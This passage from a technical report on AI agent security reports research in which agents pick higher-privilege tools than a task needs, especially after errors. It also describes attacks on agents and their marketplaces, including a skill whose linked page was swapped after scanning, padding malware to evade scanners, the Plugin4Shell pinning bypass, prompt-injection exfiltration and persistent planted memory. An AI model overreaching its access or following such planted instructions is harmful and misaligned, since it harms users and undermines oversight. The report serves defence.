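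The findings also suggest that marketplace operators should address flaws in a skill's own code before outdated packages, since an alert for every old package would send skill authors too many warnings that rarely matter. Scanners should also read the instruction file. The researchers estimate that about 910 skills had a risky installation command there, compared with about 40 that had one in the separate installation script. Six months later, 83% of the skills with confirmed flaws were still listed, with 529,181 downloads between them, so the flaws were not limited to obscure skills.

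### When the content changes after review

A scan at upload covers only the files that exist at that moment. AIR exploited this with its June 2026 test skill, brand-landingpage. The skill was for building a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool, and it instructed the agent to follow the tool's online documentation, install anything missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe observes that these instructions would be sensible for a new product. The only thing wrong was the web address, which belonged to AIR rather than Google.

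At first the address led to Google's real documentation. AIR tested scanners from Cisco and the chip maker NVIDIA, as well as those built into Skills.sh, and all of them marked the skill safe. They had examined the submitted files but not the linked page. After a few days, the maintainers of a repository with about 36,000 GitHub stars accepted the skill into their collection, where it appeared under the repository's star count. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script.

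Version pinning would not have helped, because the skill's own files never changed. The Hacker News notes that nobody outside AIR has confirmed how many agents the skill reached, but others have demonstrated the method independently. Three weeks earlier, the security firm Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on Skills.sh. The firm pointed out that an attacker can keep adjusting a package until it passes.

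A link can also become harmful even if the skill's author didn't intend it. Authors often use made-up web addresses in their examples, and someone else may already own those addresses or register them later. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the firm Manifold Security found such addresses sending visitors to scams.

A marketplace could refuse skills that fetch instructions from the web and require authors to include the documentation in the package. The documentation would then go out of date, and skills that need live information, such as prices, would still have to fetch it. Those skills need some control over what the agent does at run time, as well as a scan at upload.

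### Malicious skills that stayed up after scanning began

After the ClawHavoc campaign, ClawHub added VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan, and began blocking downloads of skills that the scanners flagged as malicious. Unit 42 examined the marketplace between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills still available.

Two of them posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and led Mac users to a data-stealing program. They repeated, word for word, the false "prerequisite" used by more than 300 skills in the original campaign. One had a "Pass" verdict and the other had none.

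The third, omnicogg, delivered its malware from a server that researchers had tied to the earlier attacks. Its author put the malicious command at the top of a file, followed by 22 MB of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip very large files to save time, and VirusTotal returned a clean result.

The other two contained no conventional malware. Money-radar offered advice on banks and brokers, but it had the agent first download a list of about 60 products and always use the publisher's referral links, which earn a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time after installation. Letssendit had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to launch a token, which Letssendit's operator bought first at the lowest price. A scanner that looks for theft of files or passwords has little to detect in either, because giving advice and making payments can be legitimate tasks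 for an agent.

These five skills are not enough to calculate the scanners' failure rate, because Unit 42 does not report how many malicious skills the scanners stopped in the same period. Missing the two TradingView skills is still hard to excuse, because they repeated a published attack almost unchanged. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them, and in June it added screening by NVIDIA.

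### How pinning failed in four coding agents

The standard defense against malicious updates is to review a plugin once and pin that version. In September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw it named Plugin4Shell, which defeated pinning in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

All four agents requested the pinned version but did not check that they had received it. Git, which stores the versions, lets a repository's owner give a branch (a line of development) a name that looks just like a commit hash. When a branch name and a hash were identical, Git delivered the branch's version. The owner could therefore supply different code while the agent reported a correct installation. Gemini CLI had a variant of this problem that involved a different name.

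The attacker had to control the plugin's repository, whether as a dishonest author, a new owner or someone using a stolen account. The user only had to have the plugin installed. AIR argues that a marketplace cannot fully solve the problem, because the agent itself uses the pin to fetch the files. A marketplace could accept plugins only from hosts that forbid such names, but this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI. The fix on the agent's side is small. After fetching the code, the agent should compare its actual hash with the pinned one and stop if they differ.

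AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Their responses differed:

- Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June. The release notes do not mention the fix.
- OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0 and listed the change publicly. AIR confirmed that the fix worked on 12 August.
- Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings on 17 September, and a check of the change log ten days later found none. GitHub's documentation described a pinned installation as safe from this kind of substitution.
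- Google replied on 4 August that it was retiring Gemini CLI and would not repair it. It had moved its consumer users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, in June.

By 18 September, none of the four had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the public identifier that companies use to track known vulnerabilities. An administrator who decides on updates by reading release notes would have had no reason to install the Claude Code update quickly. AIR has a commercial interest in such findings, but OpenAI's public change is independent evidence that the flaw was real.

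### What a pass can guarantee, and the case for curated catalogues

Of these checks, only signing and pinning can give a strict guarantee, and it is narrow. If the installer verifies the signature or pin, the user gets the exact files that a key holder issued or a reviewer examined. A clean scan or a favourable review makes harm less likely, but nobody can say by how much. Holzbauer and colleagues note that there is no reliable collection of known malicious skills to test the scanners against.

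In a curated catalogue, a reviewer examines one version of an add-on, the catalogue's operator stores a copy, and agents install only that copy. Storing the copy matters as much as the review, because an attacker who later takes over the author's repository cannot change what users receive. The Plugin4Shell trick also fails, since it depends on controlling the repository from which the agent installs. A catalogue that only links to outside repositories doesn't protect against either attack.

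Employers can now enforce such a catalogue on some platforms. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) introduces a shared plugin format for several vendors' agents. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports a setting from November 2026 that lets administrators require all skills, hooks, MCP servers and other Copilot extensions to be delivered as plugins. This gives employers a single channel to secure. Given Copilot's record on pinning, the plugins should come from repositories that the employer controls.

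Review causes delays and narrows choice. Every update needs a fresh review, so even security fixes arrive late. Automated review is cheap. Holzbauer and colleagues spent about one US cent checking a skill against its repository, and at that rate checking all the skills they collected would cost roughly $2,300. Human reviewers' time is scarce, but operators can save some of it by grouping near-identical copies of skills, of which ClawHub has thousands.

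An employer whose agents can reach customer data or live services needs far fewer add-ons than a public marketplace lists, so it can have someone read them. A person who tries several new skills a week can't realistically review them all, and will benefit more from restricting what the agent can reach than from adding another scanner.

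## How much an agent is able to do at once

People often give an agent far more access than any one task needs because they can set up a broad grant in a few minutes and don't have to widen it each time the work changes.

People were granting excess permissions before AI agents existed. Parkinson and colleagues cite a Microsoft analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. Most holders of excess permissions never use them, but text written by a stranger can lead an agent to use a permission that its owner had forgotten about.

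### What one GitHub token opens

An agent asked to summarise one repository's issues can have far more access than it needs. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a user with 50 repositories: one public project the user owns, one public project the user contributes to and 48 private ones. The user's classic token, with its 40 or so tools, works in all of them. If every tool worked on every repository, the agent would have roughly 2,000 operation–repository pairs available, while the task needs only two.

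A token that can only read that one repository would not work for the next task, so the user can either create a new token for each task or create a single classic token that covers everything.

The risks of giving an agent broad access add up because whoever controls the agent can use all its tools together. The agent's effective authority includes every operation that any of its tools can perform. Connecting a calendar to an agent that reads GitHub issues therefore exposes the calendar to anyone who can post an issue.

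The agent can also pass one tool's output to another. With about 24 read-only tools and 16 that write, it has about 384 ways to read something with one tool and write it elsewhere with another. The receiving service may not detect this, because a valid credential is not enough to establish what the agent may do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns of this limit.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

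Some combinations of capabilities are much more dangerous than others. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", described the best-known one in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can steal data from an agent that can read private data, also takes in untrusted content and has some way to send information out. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them, collecting the private data and sending it to the attacker. If any one of the three conditions is missing, this kind of theft fails.

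GitHub's MCP server alone provided all three capabilities. It could read issues that anyone can file on a public repository, read private repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes), which anyone can see on a public project. Users also combine these capabilities without noticing. An email tool exposes the agent to strangers' text, because anyone can send a message, and gives it access to a private mailbox. Tools that load web pages or images can also send out stolen data in the addresses they request, which is easy to overlook.

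According to Willison, companies have usually fixed such leaks in their own products by closing the channel that sends data out, but they cannot do this for tools that a user has combined from several sources.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule and widens two of the properties.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| What comes in | Exposure to untrusted content | A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs |
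| What it can reach | Access to private data | B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data |
| What it can affect | Ability to communicate externally | C: the agent can change state or communicate externally |

Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session. If a task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent, or the developer must supply some other reliable check.

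Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with a planted instruction to forward the user's inbox. Dropping A (untrusted input) means the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so it can't help with a message from a new customer. Dropping B (access to private data) keeps it out of the real mailbox, so it has little use outside a test environment. Dropping C (unrestricted external communication) means it can write only to trusted recipients, or the user has to check each draft. Meta concedes that users may confirm a warning without reading it.

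The session matters because an agent still has private text in its context after it loses access to the source. Parkinson and colleagues account for this in a proposed system in which a separate program issues the agent's permissions. Once a session has accessed private data, the system treats it as private until the user discards the context.

A simulated attack on the 50-repository user illustrates how the system works. A planted instruction leads the agent to request private repositories one at a time, and it obtains eight. When the agent tries to open a public pull request, the system refuses. It refuses again half an hour later, even though the agent no longer has access to the private repositories. The numbers were chosen for illustration, and the simulation did not test a working product.

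The same system gives the agent a limited budget for permissions. Each extra permission uses up part of the budget, and the amount is multiplied by *s* = 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. *s* is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The system refuses any request that would add the third. The proposal's main drawback is that it also blocks legitimate work. For example, a developer who wants to move private code into a public repository needs an exception from the owner, or a trusted step that cleans the material before handing it to a separate session.

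### Harms outside the Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's addition of state changes because planted instructions can also make an agent delete or alter things. He then added a correction noting that Meta's rule lets an agent combine untrusted input with the power to change state, which can cause harm even when the agent has no private data. Suppose an agent sorts the issues on a public project and can close them. A planted instruction could make it close them all without breaking Meta's rule.

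An agent can also do damage by mistake, without an attacker. One of Meta's sample designs is an internal coding agent that can change production systems (the ones customers use) and runs with few human interruptions. It satisfies Meta's rule because it reads only material from trusted authors, but the rule would not stop it from misunderstanding an engineer's request and deleting a live database. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not address, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

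Protecting against destructive mistakes requires limits on single operations as well as on combinations of them. The system that Parkinson and colleagues propose can ban an operation outright, such as deleting a repository. Such a ban causes little inconvenience if people rarely need the operation and can do it themselves.

Better models might eventually make the Rule of Two unnecessary. Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code's automatic approval mode in July 2026, and Willison reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. The true success rate would probably be below about 0.4% if those attempts were a random sample of what attackers will try, but attackers adapt to the defence they face. In October 2025, researchers broke 12 published defences by repeatedly refining their attacks. Their success rates were above 90% against most of the defences,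 although most had originally been reported to have rates near zero. Willison wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. Until then, an agent with all three properties still needs a limit that does not depend on the model's judgement.

### Harmless skills that do harm together

Combinations of add-ons can also get past the marketplace checks, which examine one add-on at a time. *Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that loads settings, including secret keys, from a local file, and another that sends whatever data it receives to an outside address. Both are ordinary tools for programmers. When an agent used them in one task, the second skill gained access to the keys and sent them out.

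To find out how common this is, the researchers collected 4,000 public skills and defined eight kinds of harm, such as stealing credentials or destroying files. For each kind, they chose 70 pairs of skills with complementary functions. An OpenClaw agent then used each pair in a sandbox, and the researchers counted only harms that occurred there.

When prompts described only a harmless task, the chosen pairs of skills caused the harm in 17.0% of tests, compared with 3.1% for pairs picked at random. The 17.0% figure reflects an attacker selecting the skills, so 3.1% is closer to the risk for a user who installs skills without trying to cause harm. It still isn't the probability that a given user will be harmed, because an agent may never use both skills in a pair during the same task.

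About 98% of the chosen skills passed each of three security scanners. The researchers had looked for skills that passed, so this does not measure how good the scanners are, but it does confirm that scanning each skill separately does not check the pair. When the researchers also reworded the skills' instructions, the harm rate rose to 52.3%, and more than 90% of the skills still passed each scanner.

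Checking every pair would quickly become impractical, since a user with 20 skills has 190 pairs. More capable models may not help either. With prompts that hinted at the connection between skills, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 27.9% of tests and the older GPT-4o mini in 9.7%. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of such differences between models to how well each connects the functions of several skills, which also makes a model useful.

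### Skills that do more than the task needs

A single skill can also do more than its task requires. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called deep-work, which records periods of concentrated work and charts them. When asked for the last seven days, it should read its local records and show the result, but it also tells the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the computer and its command history.

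Wu and colleagues count an action as over-privileged if the user's request does not authorise it or the task does not need it. The same action can therefore be acceptable in one task and over-privileged in another. For example, an agent may send a report to a colleague if the user asked it to, but not if the user wanted a local summary.

SkillScope, a tool for detecting over-privileged skills, maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code, then generates realistic requests that would trigger them. It runs each request with and without the suspicious action, and a language model judges whether the user still gets what they asked for when the action is removed. On 200 skills that people had labelled, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged six of the other 100.

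An analysis of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces confirmed excess privilege in 6,590, or 9.6%. Human reviewers then checked a sample of 300 of these and upheld about 94%. The method does not consider the author's motive, so the count includes careless design as well as deliberate theft. In 5,541 cases the excess came at least partly from the written instructions, and in 1,498 at least partly from code. An author who tells an agent to gather "sufficient context" may not realise how much it will collect.

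### Choosing a stronger tool than necessary

In the examples so far, the excess privilege came from an attacker or an add-on. Parkinson and colleagues cite *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that agents also overreach when nobody tells them to. The paper tested agents in 544 scenarios across areas such as databases, healthcare and business. Each scenario offered three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, and every tool could complete the task alone. For instance, an agent answering a question about a user's calendar might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that can also open email and files.

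Six of the 11 models overreached in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Models were especially likely to choose administrator access or skip a safety check, and less likely to choose a tool that affected more users or systems than the task involved.

Temporary errors made the problem worse. In the tests, the weaker tools returned simulated failures unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in only 5 scenarios. It did so in another 13 after trying one weaker tool, and in 35 more after trying two, although a third weaker tool was still available. About nine-tenths of its choices of a stronger tool followed an error.

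A network outage is a poor reason for an agent to use more authority, though a person might also try the administrator's tool after two failures, and an agent cannot always tell a brief fault from a permanent one. Outages are common in real systems, so an operator who tests an agent only when everything works will underestimate how often it uses its strongest tools.

The scenarios were simulations, and real tasks seldom offer six interchangeable tools, so the percentages are not direct estimates of failure rates in practice. The models tested are no longer the newest, but a separate test called FORTIS found substantial overreach among ten models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

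### Narrower access and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to give the agent only the tools its task requires. The agent then cannot choose an unneeded tool after an error or combine it with another. But removing a tool from the agent's list is not enough if the agent can still run commands with a credential that permits the same operation.

Giving an agent only the access a task needs requires predicting those needs in advance, which is hard to automate. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites a test in which leading models tried to set permissions before a coding task began. The models withheld access that the task required and also granted unnecessary permissions.

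When Wu and colleagues deleted every action that SkillScope had found excessive in some task, only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks (57.83%) still worked. When they instead added a condition to each action, telling the agent to take it only if the user's request called for it, all 249 worked and excessive actions fell by 88.56%. These conditions do not enforce a limit, because they are partly written instructions that the model has to interpret, and 13 of the 95 repaired skills still led to excessive actions.

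Read-only access is a sensible default because many tasks begin with reading. In another simulation by Parkinson and colleagues, an agent repairing a failing build reads the code first and asks for write access only when it has found the fault, so it holds that access for six minutes instead of 20. The user pays with an extra request when the work turns to making changes. (How long such access should last is a question about credentials.)

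An agent with read-only access cannot damage data but may still leak it. Claude's tool for fetching web pages could only read, and Anthropic had restricted the addresses it could visit. As Willison recounts, the researcher Ayush Paul got around the restriction in 2026 with a website where the agent could spell out private details letter by letter by following links. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetched, which also made it less useful for ordinary browsing.

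Willison thinks the outward channel is generally the easiest part of the trifecta to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting outgoing network requests. Planted text can still distort an answer, and the mode removes some functions. OpenAI's security chief says the mode is not meant for everyone, but that losing those functions is worthwhile for people at higher risk of attack.

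A company can use separate agents to keep private data away from text written by strangers, while still using both. For example, one agent could read public bug reports and another could work on private code. Each would need its own setup, and a person would have to carry information between them. The handover is also a weak point, because if the first agent passes on a bug report word for word, any planted instruction goes with it. Starting a new session does not help if that session reads the same public text and private code.

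### Training for restraint

Developers can also train a model to use less authority when it has a choice. General safety training does not reliably teach this, since refusing harmful requests is a different skill from limiting the authority used on legitimate ones. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. Both became much safer on a standard test of such requests, but one chose unnecessarily strong tools only slightly less often (62.5% of scenarios, down from 68.8%) and the other did so more often (60.7%, up from 50.4%).

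Instructing models to prefer the lower-privilege tool helped, though less so after errors. Training on the specific problem worked better. Rewarding models for finishing with low-privilege tools and penalising early escalation reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss of general ability.

Tu and Tu trained a model with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 1,500 tasks involving a command line and MCP tools. A program compared the authority each action used with what a reviewer had judged sufficient for the task. The researchers counted a run as a safe success only if the agent finished the task, gathered the required evidence, left everything in the correct state and did not exceed its authority.

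On 500 new tasks, training raised the rate of safe success, meaning runs that finished the task without using too much authority, from 64.36% to 98.48%. Most of that gain came from finishing more tasks, because the untrained model failed to finish about 31% of its runs. The share of runs that finished the task but used too much authority fell from an already low 4.56% to 0.79%.

The headline result also comes from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run reached 97.63%, while the other two reached about 86%. On the scenarios by Yang and colleagues, under the standard prompt, the trained model chose too strong a tool about as often as the original did (45.0% and 45.2% of cases). Training on 400 more tasks, half of them written to resemble those scenarios, reduced this to 38.05%, and adding an instruction to use the least privilege reduced it further to 26.65%. The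 restraint evidently does not carry over well to unfamiliar settings, so developers would have to keep extending the training as agents take on new kinds of work.

Tu and Tu conclude that such training is a useful additional layer but does not replace permission gates and sandboxing. At a rate of 0.79%, an agent that performs 500 tasks a week would exceed its authority in about four of them, even on the kinds of tasks it was trained for, whereas a token that lacks the permission blocks the action every time.

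## Whose credentials an agent uses and how long they last

A token's permissions determine what an agent can do, and its lifetime determines how long a thief or a misled agent can misuse those permissions. Long-lived access, like broad access, appeals to users because they only have to set it up once.

### Four ways to get access

An agent usually accesses a service with a static key, an OAuth grant, a shared service account or a managed identity of its own.

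| Method | Set-up | Where the credential is | When it expires | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static key | The user copies a key from the service's settings page. | A configuration file or environment variable | Often never, or on a date the user chose | Delete the key, then replace it wherever someone pasted it |
| OAuth grant | The user logs in and approves the request in a browser. | With the agent application or its vendor | Access token: often within an hour. Refresh token: much later | Withdraw the grant at the service |
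| Shared service account | An administrator creates one account for many users or agents. | A company server or password vault | Usually when someone changes the password or key | Disable the account, which cuts off everyone who uses it |
| Managed identity | An administrator registers the agent with the company's identity system. | The system issues a temporary credential when the agent runs. | Minutes or hours, with automatic renewal | Disable that one agent |

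A static key takes a minute to set up, and nothing reminds the user that it still exists. Local MCP servers generally depend on such keys. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current specification, makes authorization optional and recommends that local servers take credentials from their environment (the settings a program receives when it starts). People often keep those settings in plain text files, which malware like the fake Paperclip installer searches.

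OAuth is the standard behind the familiar screens that ask whether an application may access an account. The application never sees the user's password. With a remote MCP server, it works like this:

1. The agent application contacts the server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply points to an authorization server, which issues tokens. The reply should also list the scopes (named permissions, such as "files:read") that the request needs.
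2. The application opens a browser, where the user logs in and approves.
3. The browser hands the application a one-time code, which the application exchanges for an access token. It also has to present a secret that it created beforehand, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it.
4. The application sends the access token with every request. The MCP server must check that the token names it as the intended recipient, which stops a token for one server from working at another.

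Arcade, which makes software for connecting agents to tools, says an access token lasts 15 minutes to an hour. Logging in again each time one expires would be inconvenient, so the application often also receives a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without involving the user. The agent's access can therefore last much longer than any single access token.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token after each use for applications that cannot securely store a secret of their own, such as programs on a user's laptop. A stolen copy stops working once the real application renews its access. If the thief renews first, the real application's next attempt fails, so the user at least has a sign that something is wrong.

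The proposal behind the Model Context Protocol's guidance on refresh tokens describes two problems: users constantly having to log in, and applications holding long-lived tokens they cannot store safely. Applications describe their own capabilities, so a malicious one could claim to support refresh tokens to get lasting access. The protocol therefore lets authorization servers check an application's reputation or restrict refresh tokens to approved applications.

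An agent's permissions also tend to grow during a task. When a request needs a scope that the token lacks, the application requests a new token with the missing scope and all the scopes it requested before. This spares the user from approving the same access twice, but because the procedure only adds scopes, an agent that needed write access once may keep it until the grant ends. The first token can also be too broad, because the application requests every scope the server advertises if the server does not specify which ones a request needs. Under the specification, that list is meant to be minimal, but the server's developer decides what it includes.

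*MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (rohitraj.tech, 2026), a developer's guide, describes a June 2026 extension that lets an employer's identity provider, the system that staff log in to, connect an agent to every approved MCP server at login. The employer can approve servers in one place, and staff no longer have to click through a consent screen for each one. But a single login also gives the agent access to all of these servers, including those it doesn't need for that day's work.

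### Acting for a user or under a separate identity

An agent that acts on a user's behalf uses that user's access and cannot exceed it, so the service can apply its existing access rules. But the agent may inherit permissions the user has accumulated over years, and its work stops when the user leaves the company.

A separate identity for the agent can have much narrower permissions than any employee's. An administrator can disable it without locking anyone out, and it suits work that belongs to a team. Parkinson and colleagues note that industry guidance recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity with a specific scope. They add that this is hard for general-purpose agents, because any fixed set of permissions that covers all their tasks is too broad for each individual task.

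Separate identities also create a risk that delegation avoids. Suppose a company gives its HR assistant an account that can read every salary, because managers need salary reports. An intern who cannot open the payroll system asks the assistant what a colleague earns. The assistant queries the payroll system from its own account, which has permission, so the intern gets the answer without stealing anything or hiding an instruction in a document.

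This is another confused deputy problem. Corgea, a security company, says it happens when an MCP server uses its own broad privileges instead of the requesting user's. *Why MCP security is different* partly blames the protocol, which does not inherently identify to the server the user who started a request. An OAuth token can identify the user, so the problem is worst at servers that skip authorization or use one account for everyone.

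The usual remedy is to allow a request only if both the user and the agent have permission. This blocks the intern and also stops a manager with full payroll rights from using a read-only assistant to change a salary. Each request has to carry both identities, and every service behind the agent has to check them, but many older services can check only one.

The Model Context Protocol forbids a server from forwarding the user's token to another service. The server must obtain a separate token for each service it calls. Forwarding is unsafe because a server that accepts tokens meant for other services can give attackers a way to use stolen ones, and because the forwarded request may appear in logs under the wrong identity.

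Some go-between servers have a further weakness because they use a single registered identity at an outside service for all the applications that connect through them. After a user approves that identity once, the outside service may store the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker can then register an application with the go-between and send the user a link. When the user clicks it, the outside service skips the consent screen because of the earlier approval, and the attacker's application gains access. The specification requires the go-between to ask the user about each new application before it forwards the request, which adds one screen per application.

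### Work on standards for agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on agent identity but has not settled the main questions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., February 2026) proposes a project to show how companies can apply existing standards to agents. Besides OAuth, it lists SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across many systems.

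Much of the paper consists of questions for the public, including whether an agent's identity should last beyond one task and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. Another question concerns combined data. A user may have permission to read each of 20 documents, but the agent's summary of all 20 could reveal something the user should not know. Checking the user's access to each document would not prevent this.

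The project covers agents inside organisations but not agents from untrusted outsiders. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST staff have continued with a series of posts, including Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October.

Guidance on protecting tokens is further along. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on 15 September. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), the guidelines cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens.

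The July 2026 revision of MCP made it harder to confuse one authorization server with another. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* argues that the revision improves how an application logs in to a server but leaves agent identity, delegation and audit to each company. Tigera benefits from that conclusion because it sells security software, but NIST has raised open questions about the same gaps.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

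In August 2025, a thief used access tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot for corporate websites, to copy data from hundreds of companies. Drift, which belonged to the sales software company Salesloft, stored the OAuth tokens that connected it to its customers' other services. The most common of these was Salesforce, where companies keep customer records and support requests.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* publishes the findings of Mandiant, the security firm that investigated the breach. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The attacker also used Salesloft's GitHub personal access tokens, a kind of static key, to search for further secrets. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud storage at Amazon Web Services and obtained the customers' OAuth tokens. When Salesloft published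 this outline in September, CyberScoop noted that the company had not explained how the attacker got into either system or why the tokens were kept in the cloud storage.

In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) date the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 August and at least 18 August. They found no flaw in Salesforce itself. The attacker exported large volumes of records and searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. Larsen told CyberScoop that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* reports that the attacker used a program to automate the theft at each one.

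The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed its own case almost minute by minute from the logs that remained after the attack. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August and spent parts of the next few days counting records and learning the system's limits. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Customers had pasted credentials into some support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

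Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August, after the known Salesforce thefts. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not tell them that anyone had stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Cloudflare learned that it was a victim on 23 August. On 28 August, Google found that the attacker had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

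The clean-up was easier for OAuth tokens than for static API keys. Salesloft could invalidate all the affected OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key had to revoke the key in that service themselves.

Short-lived access tokens alone might not have helped, because a thief with the refresh token, or with continued access to Drift's storage, could have obtained new ones. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week, but its attacker took only five days from first login to theft. Restricting where a token works would have protected customers better. Genuine Drift traffic came from a known list of internet addresses, and the attacker logged in from others. A customer that accepted Drift's token only from the listed addresses would have blocked those logins, unless the attacker had relayed them through Drift's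 own servers.

The simplest protection was never to have connected Drift to Salesforce. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift on its website without this connection and says this greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. In return, it gave up the automatic transfer of chat contacts into its sales records.

### Access that survives without a stolen token

Revoking a token does not always remove an attacker. In the Drift case, the attacker added a guest user and created workflows in Salesloft's GitHub account. These were separate from the access used to create them, so changing the original password or key might have left them in place.

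Several features of agent platforms can preserve an attacker's influence in a similar way, such as the saved notes and project instruction file that Claude Code loads. If a planted instruction causes an agent to save a line such as "send a copy of each build log to this address", later sessions will begin with that line in the context. Even if the user has changed every password in the meantime, the agent will follow the line using the new credentials. An instruction file in a shared repository can affect every colleague who opens the project.

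Saved settings can also run code. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns of malicious start-up commands in an application's configuration. The harness may run such a command each time it launches the corresponding server, without any decision by the model.

A registered tool server also stays connected until somebody removes it. *Why MCP security is different* points out that the operator of a remote server can change its tool descriptions at any time, so a server that was harmless when the user added it can later feed the agent new instructions. Scheduled jobs carry a similar risk because they run after the user has logged off, often with a credential stored for that purpose.

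Users want memory so they don't have to repeat their preferences, and scheduled jobs so that work gets done overnight. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent propose changes to its instruction files, settings, schedules and tool servers, but have a person or a separate program apply them, although the agent will then learn a user's habits more slowly. After an incident, investigators should check all these places before issuing new credentials, since a compromised setup would receive the new ones too.

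### Short leases and just-in-time access

Just-in-time access gives an agent a permission when a task needs it and withdraws it after a fixed period, called a lease. Companies already use it for human administrators. A request may succeed automatically, need approval or fail, depending on the role and the sensitivity of the system.

Agents can also use short-lived credentials with limited access. A GitHub App, an add-on with its own identity on GitHub, can issue tokens that expire after an hour and are restricted to named repositories and permissions. The hard part is deciding which requests to grant without asking the user each time.

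Parkinson and colleagues propose an answer called elastic least privilege, the system whose ban on dangerous combinations came up earlier. It sets three levels of authority:

- The **baseline** is what the agent always holds, at no cost.
- The **envelope** is the most it can obtain without a change of policy by its owner.
- The **ceiling** is a set of operations and combinations that it can never hold, at any price.

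Between the baseline and the ceiling, each extra permission has a price per minute. A separate program, the issuer, grants permissions and charges for them. The total price is

cost per minute = *s* × the sum of (*h* × *w*) over all extra permissions held

Here *w* is the power of a permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. The surcharge *h* starts at 1 and rises with each recent request, so it climbs quickly during a burst of requests. More powerful permissions also have shorter leases, at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

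Holding permissions uses up the agent's budget, which refills over time. If the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws every permission above the baseline. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission uses and can return one early to stop using budget on it.

### A worked example

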